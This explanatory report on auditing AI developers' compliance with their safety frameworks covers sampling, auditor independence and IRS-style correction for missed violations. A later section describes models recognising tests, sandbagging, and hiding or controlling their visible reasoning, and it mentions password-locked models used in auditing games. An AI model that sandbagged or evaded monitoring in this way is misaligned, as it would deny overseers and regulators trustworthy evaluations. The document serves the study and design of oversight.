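With only 100 decisions on the list, a regulator could consider auditing them all. This would remove the sampling error, give a full result for each developer, and end any argument about how the auditors chose their cases. It would also find every violation the auditors could recognise, whereas the sample of 40 found seven of an estimated 18.

Auditing every model is difficult because each audit takes time. To judge whether a developer wrongly cleared a model, auditors may have to rerun tests or try harder than the developer did to bring out a dangerous ability. If the budget pays for 40 thorough audits, auditing all 100 models leaves only 40% of that time for each. If these quicker audits caught only half of the violations, a full count would find 9 when the true number was 18. Readers might take the 9 as exact because a full count has no sampling error.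 The sample's range of 8 to 28 is wide, but it includes the true number and shows readers the uncertainty.

A full audit also becomes less practical as the list grows. If developers have to list every update and internal use, the list could soon contain thousands of decisions, many of them trivial. A sample would remain practical because its precision depends much more on how many cases the auditor examines than on the length of the list.

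For an industry of this size, the best design is probably to audit all 20 decisions declared above a threshold, because a missing safeguard is most dangerous there, and a random 30 of the other 80. That would take 50 audits instead of 40 and reduce the standard error only slightly, from 4.9 to 4.7. The main benefit of the ten extra audits would be that every declared high-risk model is examined. If the budget later grew, more audits would be most useful among the other 80 decisions, which account for all of the remaining sampling error.

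## Getting access and keeping auditors independent

A random draw determines which scope decisions auditors examine, but auditors can judge those decisions only if the developer gives them access to its records. They also have to be free to report what they find. An auditor whose next contract depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient, and good sampling doesn't correct for that.

### The evidence behind a scope decision

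Suppose a developer decides that a new model is below its threshold for cyberattacks and publishes one test score. To judge the decision, an auditor has to know how many times the developer ran the test, which version of the model it tested, and who decided what the result meant.

Discarded runs matter because scores vary from run to run. If a model is exactly at the threshold, each run has an even chance of scoring below it. A developer that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of reporting a genuine score below the threshold.

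It matters which versions an audit covers, because developers keep many at once. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list training checkpoints, internal research models, previews for partners, versions for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly find that the flagship model is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company, an error they call "portfolio blindness".

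The table lists the main evidence. Each confidentiality rating is the one that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives to the closest type of source.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| All test results, including discarded runs | Whether the developer kept only favourable scores | High |
| Version histories and system logs | Whether the tested model is the one in use | High |
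| Records of internal use and computing | Models and uses that the developer never assessed | High |
| Minutes and approval emails about thresholds | When the developer decided, on what grounds, and who objected | Medium |
| Staff interviews | Practices that nobody wrote down | Medium |

Interviews can reveal problems as well as provide background. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management.

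### Checking the paperwork and re-running the tests

Auditors can find some violations just by reading the developer's records. If a framework requires an assessment before release and the developer first assessed the model a week after release, the dates are enough to prove a violation. Records can also show that the developer never switched on a safeguard it had promised.

The paperwork may look correct even when a developer has wrongly cleared a model, so auditors have to test the model themselves. Repeating the developer's own test on the same model shows whether the developer reported the result honestly. To find out whether the result was right, auditors can use their own methods and try harder to bring out the dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria for success, rather than confirm the ones the company selected.

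Under the own-rule standard, the framework's wording determines what a harder test proves. If the framework requires safeguards once a model *has* an ability, and the auditor shows that the model had it, the developer failed to meet a duty. If the developer promised only to run certain tests and act on the scores, it may have kept its word. Auditors should also use only techniques that existed on the day of the decision. Otherwise, each advance in testing would turn old decisions into violations.

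### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and they describe three versions of this review. Estimating the compliance gap requires a similar check.

In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms works from documents such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by managers. It grades the company against the framework as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the middle version, an AI evaluation firm joins the review, which takes place every year and also covers internal procedures and staff interviews. In the comprehensive version, the accounting firm brings in several kinds of specialist, who can also examine logs, test results and the models themselves. The company publishes a summary and delays some releases until it complies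 in key areas.

In a minimalist review, the reviewer could rarely judge a scope decision because they would see hardly any unpublished test results. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage the first two versions today, but the most useful version would have to come later.

The more demanding versions use controls, specific procedures that a reviewer can mark as in place or not. Their examples include a meeting after each release to check that the safety case, the developer's documented argument that the model is safe, still holds. The reviewer tests a random set of controls, but controls are the wrong unit for estimating compliance. A company could have 90% of its controls in place and still make the wrong scope decision for half of its models. The reviewer could instead draw scope decisions at random and check whether the relevant controls worked in each.

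Homewood and colleagues would also let companies exempt sources they consider especially sensitive or costly to provide. That may be a reasonable concession for a first voluntary review, but auditors estimating compliance can't allow it, since a developer could exempt the records most likely to show a violation.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start from how much confidence an audit can justify. They define four levels, and give the costs as loose estimates.

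| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system through its API | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, test logs and interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
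| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year and thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

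Level 2 is probably the lowest level suitable for auditing scope decisions, because it is the first at which auditors reproduce a sample of the developer's tests and compare written policy with practice. Its main weakness is that auditors must assume the areas they examine resemble the rest. Random sampling replaces that assumption with a margin of error, but auditors would still need the computing records available at level 3 to find hidden models reliably.

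### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI are about to hire external auditors. On 29 September 2026, their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

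webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's terms. Each company promises to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks those controls. It must also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

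The companies set dates on 3 December, with SpaceX taking part in place of xAI. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they committed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

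These terms have two strengths. They cover training, so auditors could examine models before release, and they give auditors a way to reach board members who didn't make the decisions under review. But an auditor who checks only whether controls work may miss whether the developer applied them to the right models. A company could have excellent controls on every model it considers dangerous and still wrongly exclude a dangerous one. Whether auditors examine such exclusions will depend on contracts that the companies negotiate themselves.

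The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has also issued initial best practices for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues welcome them as an early step, but the assessments remain voluntary.

### Who picks, who pays and what becomes public

| Arrangement | Who picks the cases | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homewood and colleagues, minimalist | The company largely determines what the reviewer sees | The company | That a review took place |
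| Homewood and colleagues, comprehensive | The reviewer draws controls at random | The company | A summary report |
| Brundage and colleagues, levels 1 and 2 | The contract sets the scope, which the auditor can adjust | Usually the company, until someone develops an alternative | A summary of scope, assurance level and conclusions |
| Brundage and colleagues, level 3 | The auditor, who can examine anything | Someone other than the company | The same kind of summary |
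| White House accord | No reported rule | No reported rule, but the company hires the auditor | No reported rule |

All of these arrangements would need changes to produce an estimate of compliance. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a level 1 conclusion, in which auditors spend three weeks on a system and find no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is useful to a customer, but an analyst can't combine a dozen like it into a compliance rate.

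To support an estimate, the auditor should publish, for each group of decisions, how many were on the list, how many were drawn, the chance of selection, and how many it coded as met, not met or disputed. It should also give the level of assurance and the number of times a developer refused access. Publishing these figures for the whole industry would reveal no test questions, model weights or product plans.

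Two ordinary audit practices would also need to change. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for safety, but the auditor must still record the decision as it stood at the deadline. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. For an estimate, it is safer to treat a refusal like missing records and code the decision "disputed".

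### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

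Under the new rules, the experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and engineers took measurements there too, for comparison.

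Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the difference came mainly from incentives rather than skill. The factories audited under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

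Errors this large would make the estimate badly wrong even if the sample were perfect. If auditors in the invented industry reported the same fraction of violations as Gujarat's did under the old rules, and there were actually 18 violations, they would report about two (18 × 7/59), fewer than the four the public already knew about.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An AI regulator that adopted central payment but let developers keep choosing their auditors couldn't count on the same result. All the main parts have a workable equivalent:

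- **Assignment.** A public body excludes auditors with conflicts of interest and draws from the rest. The developer then can't reward a lenient auditor with repeat business.
- **Payment.** Developers pay into a common fund according to their revenue. Charging for each listed decision would encourage them to leave decisions off the list.
- **Back-checks.** A second team repeats some of the audits, perhaps eight of 40, without seeing the first team's results.

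Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar to the last of these, in which an oversight body has a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeated audits also provide data for estimating how many violations auditors miss.

The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on measurement. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker, so a mismatch between teams would be weaker evidence of dishonesty. There are also far fewer AI developers and auditors than there were factories and audit firms, and they know each other. The basic problem is still the same, because an auditor that wants the client's next contract gains from a favourable finding.

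### Secrecy, cost and scarce experts

Developers have good reason to worry about security, because an auditor could leak product plans or thieves could steal sensitive files from the auditor's computers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This figure shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't measure how often a review leads to a breach.

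They propose borrowing methods from banks and defence contractors, such as vetting reviewers, recording every file they open, and showing them the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Auditors can also run most tests without holding the model's weights. Newer technical protections are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which secure hardware protected both the model and the tests, but the trial used only small systems that weren't in production. For now, the most sensitive work will probably have to take place on the developer's premises. Random sampling helps a little, because auditors need full records only for the decisions they sample.

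A harder problem is that staff may stop writing down the awkward parts of discussions about a threshold if auditors can read them. They may also fear that a written warning will later be used as evidence of negligence. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Requiring a dated, written reason for every scope decision would also help, because auditors would then treat a missing record as a disputed case rather than as compliance.

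Forty separate audits at the level 2 price would cost at least $40 million. But a single engagement could cover several of a developer's decisions, and one at each of the twelve developers with published frameworks would start at about $12 million in total, although thorough retesting would add to that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's heavier duties, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue. That seems affordable for large developers, but Homewood and colleagues warn that it may not be for small ones, because some costs stay the same however narrow the review is.

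The shortage of experts may be the most serious constraint. In Homewood and colleagues' comparison, accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have little experience of compliance reviews. Combining the two is sensible, but evaluation firms often depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Many individual experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They also propose training academic researchers as auditors, which would give a public body more people to choose from.

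### Who could order a random audit today

No public body appears to have an explicit mandate to audit scope decisions at random. The European Commission comes closest. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine providers that refuse. But the Act links these evaluations to gaps in the documents or to concerns about systemic risk, and it doesn't mention random selection. The Commission might be able to justify random audits, but its authority to conduct them is uncertain.

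New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to use its rule-making power to require random audits once the state's law takes effect. California's Attorney General can obtain internal records through a lawsuit, but that is a targeted inquiry into a suspected violation.

At the federal level, access depends on developers' consent. The accord is voluntary, and so is the pre-release government review of models that Trump established by executive order in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Private auditors such as METR can see only what a developer agrees to show them.

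Audits that depend on a company's consent could still produce useful data. The six companies could use their new contracts to require the auditor to sample scope decisions at random and publish the counts. But the results would cover only the companies that agreed. At least six of the twelve developers with published frameworks haven't signed the accord, and a developer that expects to do badly has the most reason to stay out.

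## Correcting for violations that auditors miss

Even auditors with a random sample, full access and no reason to be lenient will overlook some violations. In the invented industry, the estimate of 18 violations in 100 decisions includes only the kind that the auditors recognised. What they find depends on two rates:

rate found = true rate × detection rate

The detection rate is the probability that an audit finds a violation that is present. For now, the formula assumes that auditors never report a violation that isn't there.

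One audit team's results reveal only the product of the two rates. If the team finds violations at a rate of 18%, any of these combinations could be true:

| Detection rate | True violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 90% |

Auditing more decisions would make the 18% more precise, but it wouldn't show which row is correct. The results rule out only detection rates below 18%, because the true rate would then have to exceed 100%. Narrowing the choice further requires estimating how much the audits miss, a problem the IRS has worked on since the 1970s.

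### The multiplier of 3.28

The IRS used to correct its audit results with figures that came mostly from a study of 1976 tax returns, which Feinstein (1991) describes in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*. Examiners audited the returns in the usual way. In a second round, examiners re-audited some of them using records about the taxpayers that they didn't normally have, and found considerable evasion that the first round had missed. The IRS combined these results with special studies of items such as tips to calculate multipliers for different kinds of income and deduction, which ranged from 1.0 to 3.28.

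A multiplier of 3.28 means that examiners missed $228 of unreported income for every $100 they found, so they detected only about 30%. Brian Erard and Jonathan Feinstein explain in the IRS's *Recent Research on Tax Administration and Compliance*, a volume of papers from a 2011 conference, that the IRS applied this multiplier only to amounts that examiners found without third-party documents such as wage forms. The average multiplier across all amounts was therefore well below 3.28.

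The study was valuable because examiners looked at the same returns twice, the second time with extra documents, which gave direct evidence of what the first look missed. But the IRS applied the resulting figure to a wide range of income types, and kept using it after it had started giving examiners those documents from the beginning. The extra documents also couldn't reveal income that nobody had documented. An AI regulator that borrowed the figure would assume that its auditors were as good at finding wrongly cleared models as American tax examiners were at finding undeclared income in 1976.

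### Comparing examiners with each other

Feinstein's alternative, detection-controlled estimation, uses the differences between examiners to estimate the violations and the detection rate together, without requiring repeat audits.

If one examiner finds underreporting on 60% of returns and another finds it on 30% of comparable returns from similar taxpayers, the difference must come from the examiners. The second therefore catches half as many evaders as the first. If the first catches every evader, 60% of the taxpayers are evading and the second examiner's detection rate is 50%.

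Real cases are never perfectly comparable, so Feinstein used two equations to separate differences between taxpayers from differences between examiners. In simplified notation, the violation equation is:

*v* = *Xβ* + *ε*

Here *X* stands for facts about the taxpayer, such as income, age, marital status and whether they run a business or a farm. The weights *β* are how much each fact matters, and *ε* is chance variation. The taxpayer underreports income by *v* if *v* is above zero, and is honest otherwise.

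The detection equation has the same form:

*d* = *Zγ* + *η*

*Z* stands for facts about the audit, including the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return and a separate term for each examiner who handled at least 15 cases. When *d* is between zero and one, it is the share of the evasion that the examiner finds. The examiner finds nothing if *d* is zero or less, and everything if it is one or more.

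The IRS sees neither *v* nor *d*, only the amount that the examiner reports. A clean audit can mean an honest taxpayer or a missed violation, so its probability is:

P(clean audit) = 1 − P(evasion) × P(the examiner finds some of it)

A computer then searches for the weights that make the actual audit results most probable.

Feinstein applied the model to 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had enough cases to get their own term in the model. On average, examiners detected about half of the evasion, so the multipliers for detected evasion were 1.94 and 1.96, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 2.4. The resulting estimate of the 1987 tax gap was $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion from the IRS's older method. This agreement is encouraging because the methods are very different, although both would miss income that no examiner could find.

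### Why the absolute level is uncertain

Comparing examiners shows who detects more, but not how much the whole group misses. Feinstein gives an extreme example in which the data can't determine this amount. If the equations take a certain exponential form, doubling everyone's evasion and halving every examiner's detection rate fits the data equally well.

With other equations, the answer depends on the assumed shape of the distributions and on the top examiners, who are assumed to be close to perfect. The top examiners' estimated detection rates ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. Tax officials expect false deductions to be easier to catch than hidden income, because deductions leave a paper trail, but the estimated detection rate was slightly lower for deductions. Feinstein treats this as a reason for caution about the absolute rates.

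Erard and Feinstein illustrate the same difficulty with a simulation of three examiners who detect about 30%, 50% and 80% of the noncompliance on a return. If each examined an equal share of the noncompliance, they would find 53% altogether. Scaling the two weaker examiners' findings up to the level of the strongest raises the estimate to 80%, which still leaves out a fifth. To estimate the rest, the analyst has to assume something about how noncompliance is distributed, for instance that a few people hide very large amounts.

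It can also be hard to decide whether a fact belongs in the equation for violations or the one for detection. Examiners in Feinstein's data seemed to detect more on returns with more forms, although complicated returns should be harder to audit. Feinstein couldn't tell whether examiners tried harder on those returns or people with complicated returns evaded more.

### A version for yes-or-no violations

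Feinstein had introduced this kind of model in earlier work, including a 1989 study of more than 1,000 safety inspections at US nuclear power plants. There too, a report of no violations could mean a well-run plant or an inattentive inspector. The early models treated detection as all or nothing, whereas the tax model lets an examiner find part of the evasion.

The all-or-nothing version suits scope decisions better, because auditors code each one as met or not met rather than measuring an amount. For AI audits, the model would be:

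P(team records a violation) = P(violation, given the decision) × P(detection, given the audit)

The first probability could depend on the developer, the type of duty and how close the model's test scores were to the threshold. The second could depend on the audit team, its access and the hours it spent. A regulator could also assign files to teams at random, which would make the teams' cases comparable, so the analyst would rely less on statistical adjustments.

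### What the correction does to the US tax gap

The IRS now uses detection-controlled estimation to calculate what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. GAO reports that this raised the estimate of individual underreporting for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, whose income few third parties report, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

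| | Before the correction | After the correction | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual underreporting | $145 billion | $278 billion | 52% |
| Sole proprietors | $34 billion | $80 billion | 43% |

Nearly half of the published figure is therefore tax that no examiner found. The correction was even larger in the past, roughly tripling the estimate for 2006–2013, according to *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* (Hemel, Holtzblatt and Rosenthal, 2022). Nobody has established why it shrank. When GAO reviewed the IRS's work, the agency hadn't investigated the causes of undetected noncompliance, and managers in the division that carries out the audits were unfamiliar with the method.

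Examiners miss the most where nobody directs them to look. For income that third parties report in detail, Erard and Feinstein estimated a multiplier of 1.46 if IRS staff had marked the item for examination and 5.37 if they hadn't. For business income, the multiplier was 2.92 if the taxpayer had filed the relevant form and 16.4 if not. In many of these cases the examiner never looked at the item, so the higher figures partly reflect the audit's scope rather than the examiner's skill. An auditor who examines only the duties that an AI developer acknowledges could miss many violations for the same reason.

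### The 15-return rule

The IRS generally estimates an examiner's detection rate for a type of income only if the examiner has audited at least 15 returns that report it. With fewer, luck could easily make an average examiner look excellent or careless. Even 15 is a low minimum, because an examiner who finds violations in 30% of cases in the long run will find them in fewer than three or more than six cases in about a quarter of batches of 15.

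GAO notes that the smaller random samples of recent years may make the rule harder to satisfy. IRS officials said they might have to add older data or results from ordinary audits.

AI auditors would have far less data. If two teams split the 40 audits in the invented industry, each would have 20 cases, which would satisfy the rule overall but probably not for each type of violation. A regulator would still learn very little from comparing them. If the teams were equally good and found seven violations between them, one would find at least twice as many as the other about 41% of the time by chance. The regulator would need to combine several years of audits before using the method.

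### Strict examiners and mistaken findings

The method's estimate is too low if every examiner, including the best, misses a certain kind of violation. It may be too high if some examiners report violations that aren't there, because the method may scale up the other examiners' results to match.

Hemel and colleagues illustrate the second point with an example. Three examiners audit similar businesses and find, on average, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000 of unreported income. The method treats the third as the most skilled and, if that examiner detects everything, multiplies the first one's findings by ten and the second one's by two. But the third examiner may be the most aggressive, recommending changes that the others would consider unjustified.

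As evidence, they cite ordinary audits, where the IRS ultimately assessed only 63% of the additional tax that examiners recommended in 2015–2019, after internal appeals and other reductions. The IRS bases its tax gap estimates on examiners' recommendations, so the estimates may include tax that taxpayers didn't owe. But the reductions probably overstate examiners' errors, because appeals officers may also reduce a claim to avoid the risk and cost of a lawsuit. Hemel and colleagues also list reasons why the estimates may be too low, and they don't conclude that the estimates are too high overall. They argue that the tax gap has no exact size where the law is ambiguous.

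They also point out that the IRS scales up the income that people failed to report but not the income that they reported by mistake, as if examiners caught every such mistake. In AI audits, the equivalent would be searching hard for models that a developer wrongly cleared while ignoring evidence that a supposedly missing assessment had taken place.

Wrong findings change the original formula. If auditors also record violations in some compliant decisions, the true rate is:

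(rate found − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If auditors record violations in 18% of decisions and detect 50% of actual violations, the true violation rate would be 36%, assuming no false alarms. If they also wrongly recorded violations in 5% of compliant decisions, the true rate would be (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 29%.

False alarms are a particular danger for AI audits because safety frameworks contain many vague terms. The team that reads a term like "meaningful" most strictly would find the most violations and so look the most skilled. An AI auditor should therefore have a separate panel review each finding, without knowing which team made it, before anyone calculates a detection rate. The calculation should exclude disputed cases, so that a strict reading of an ambiguous sentence doesn't count as skill.

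### Evasion that every examiner misses

Comparing examiners doesn't help when none of them can see the violation. Guyton and colleagues show how much this problem affected audits of the richest Americans. In random audits for 2006–2013, examiners found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income overall, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01% of the income distribution. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the very rich underreported a much smaller share of their income than most people.

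Later enforcement suggested that random audits had missed offshore tax evasion. After 2008, the US government obtained records from foreign banks and offered people a way to disclose hidden accounts without facing prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched the people who came forward to earlier random audits. They found 41 taxpayers whose audits had covered foreign account reporting and who later disclosed an account in a tax haven for the first time. Examiners had noticed a problem in fewer than five of these cases. The sample is small, and some of the 41 may have had innocent reasons for not reporting an account, but such a low number is hard to explain unless the audits missed most offshore evasion.

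Evasion through private businesses was also hard to find, because examiners who audited an owner usually didn't check whether the business had reported its income correctly. Separate random audits of one type of business found that more than 20% of net income went unreported. After correcting for both problems, Guyton and colleagues estimated that the top 1% failed to report 16% of their true income, including 6 percentage points of sophisticated evasion that the random audits had missed.

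They stress that these failures reflect the procedures of that period and aren't inherent in random audits. The IRS has since tested whether other specialists would do better by having two groups of examiners independently review returns with incomes above $30 million. According to GAO, the specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues from the regular examiners in the first results. If the regular examiners all miss those issues, detection-controlled estimation can't correct for them.

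The most sophisticated AI developers may resemble the richest taxpayers. They have the most internal models, the most complicated records and the staff to defend a generous interpretation of their frameworks. If auditors found fewer violations at these companies, the reason might be that the companies are more careful or that their violations are harder to find.

### How AI auditors could miss a violation

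Auditors can miss a violation in the paperwork through carelessness, but a wrongly cleared model is harder to catch, partly because the test may not draw out what the model can do. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, an auditor who tries ten times will see no successes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An attacker could try many more times. Better instructions, additional tools or further training might also raise the success rate well above what the auditor saw.

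Auditors may also test the wrong version of a model. A public version that refuses dangerous requests can get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities even if it has them. The "helpful-only" version that staff may use internally might easily get a high score. Two teams that received the same unsuitable version could reach the same wrong result.

The third difficulty has no real equivalent in tax. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by deliberately performing worse (sandbagging). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that the leading models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its evaluations, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation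 in 96% of cases.

That figure means that auditors can't assume a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. It doesn't show that the model hid anything, because a model can suspect a test and still do its best, and the evaluation concerned the model's conduct rather than the dangerous abilities that most thresholds describe.

Auditors can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this check is also becoming less reliable. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

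The detection rate for wrongly cleared models could therefore fall from one year to the next even if auditors become more skilled. A regulator would have to measure it again for each new generation of models, and couldn't use one figure for decades as the IRS did with 3.28.

### Ways to measure the detection rate

| Method | What it measures best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Second independent team | Oversights and differences in judgement | Violations that both teams miss |
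| Planted violations | Detection of familiar kinds of violation | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Re-testing with later methods | Abilities that earlier tests failed to draw out | Missing safeguards and models that the developer didn't keep |

The simplest option is to have a second team repeat the audit. GAO reports that the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice, which makes the IRS's correction difficult to check. An AI regulator could avoid this restriction by writing repeat audits into its rules or contracts from the start. As with back-checks, the second team should work independently of the first. Feinstein mentions a related idea from discussions with IRS researchers, which is to give a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners and use their results to calibrate everyone else. An AI regulator could give its strongest team several times the usual hours on a few randomly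 chosen files.

An independent body could test auditors with planted violations, for which it knows the right answers. It could prepare realistic files in which, for example, the developer tested a model only after releasing it or left its worst test results out of the summary. It would mix these with the real files and count how many the auditors caught. To check the auditors' technical skill, it could give them a model whose dangerous ability appears only after someone enters a secret password. The violation count would exclude the planted cases.

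AISI has used a similar approach in research. In December 2025, it published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one side prepares models with a known problem and the other tries to identify them. AISI also uses a program to look for models cheating in its tests, and it estimated how many cases the program missed by checking it against examples that staff had found by hand. It still describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds, which seems right because the examples staff found are probably easier to detect than the ones they missed.

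Auditors may recognise a planted file as artificial, and they may work harder if they know that some files are planted. The extra effort is welcome as long as every audit is equally likely to contain a planted file. Otherwise, the measured detection rate will apply only to audits in which auditors were watching for one.

Re-testing is the only one of the three that can reveal what all auditors missed at the time. The developer would have to keep a copy of each version it had cleared, and the auditor would test it again a year or two later with better techniques. If the new test reveals a dangerous ability, auditors should check whether methods available on the day of the decision would have revealed it too. If so, the first audit missed a violation. If not, the original code stands under the own-rule standard, but the regulator still learns that a dangerous model may be in use without the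 right safeguards.

### A second look at the 40 files

In the invented industry, the first team examined 40 decisions and found seven violations, which gave the estimate of 18 in 100. A second team then examined the same 40 decisions and found five violations, three of which the first team had also found.

| | Found by the second team | Not found by the second team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the first team | 3 | 4 | 7 |
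| Not found by the first team | 2 | 2.7 (estimated) | 4.7 |
| Total | 5 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The correction works like the estimate of decisions missing from two lists:

1. The first team had already found three of the second team's five violations, so its estimated detection rate is 3/5, or 60%.
2. Assume that it also found 60% of the violations that the second team missed.
3. The 18 violations are then 60% of the total, so the total is 18 / 0.6 = 30 in 100 decisions.

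The second team doesn't have to be better than the first at finding violations. Here it found only three of the first team's seven, or 43%. The method works as long as the second team's five findings are genuine and representative of all the violations in the files.

Part of the increase doesn't depend on that assumption. The second team found two violations that the first had missed, and each stands for two or 2.67 decisions, depending on which group it came from. Adding them raises the estimate from 18 to between 22 and 23. The rest of the increase, seven or eight, is violations that neither team found.

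The calculation also uses one detection rate for both groups of decisions, although missing safeguards may be easier to spot than wrongly cleared models. If the first team had caught every violation among the models declared above a threshold and 60% of the rest, the total would be 2 + 16 / 0.6, or about 29. This is close to the single-rate estimate of 30 because most of the estimated violations are in the second group.

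### How uncertain the 60% is

Five violations are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A 95% interval covers the rates that could plausibly have produced three detections out of five. If the true rate were about 15%, the first team would have found three or more violations only about 2.5% of the time. If it were about 95%, the team would have found three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 15% to 95%.

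If auditors detect 95% of violations, correcting for the ones they miss raises the estimate from 18 violations to 19. If they detect only 15%, the estimate rises to 120, which is more than the 100 decisions on the list. The second look makes it likely that the first estimate was too low, but barely limits by how much. This range also leaves out the uncertainty in the 18, which itself comes from a sample.

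To measure a detection rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points, the second team would have to find about 92 violations. At five violations per 40 files, that would take more than 700 repeat audits. A check on auditors' honesty might repeat eight audits, which would find about one violation. Such a check could still discourage careless or lenient work, but it would find too few violations to correct for the ones auditors miss.

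Besides varying by chance, the estimated total can be too low because two teams tend to notice the same obvious violations. Suppose a larger set of files contains ten obvious violations and ten subtle ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious violation and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. Each team would find about ten of the 20, so the real detection rate is 50%. But about eight of those ten would be the same for both teams, so the calculation would give a detection rate of 82% and a total of about 12 violations instead of 20.

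Teams with very different skills can cause the opposite error. If one team mostly reads records and the other mostly tests models, they will find few of the same violations, and the corrected total will be too high. Each team should therefore read records and test models, and the analyst should compare their results separately for each type of violation when there are enough cases.

A single mistaken finding can also change the estimate considerably. If one of the two violations that only the second team reported was not a real violation, the first team's estimated detection rate would be 3/4 and the estimated total would be 24 instead of 30.

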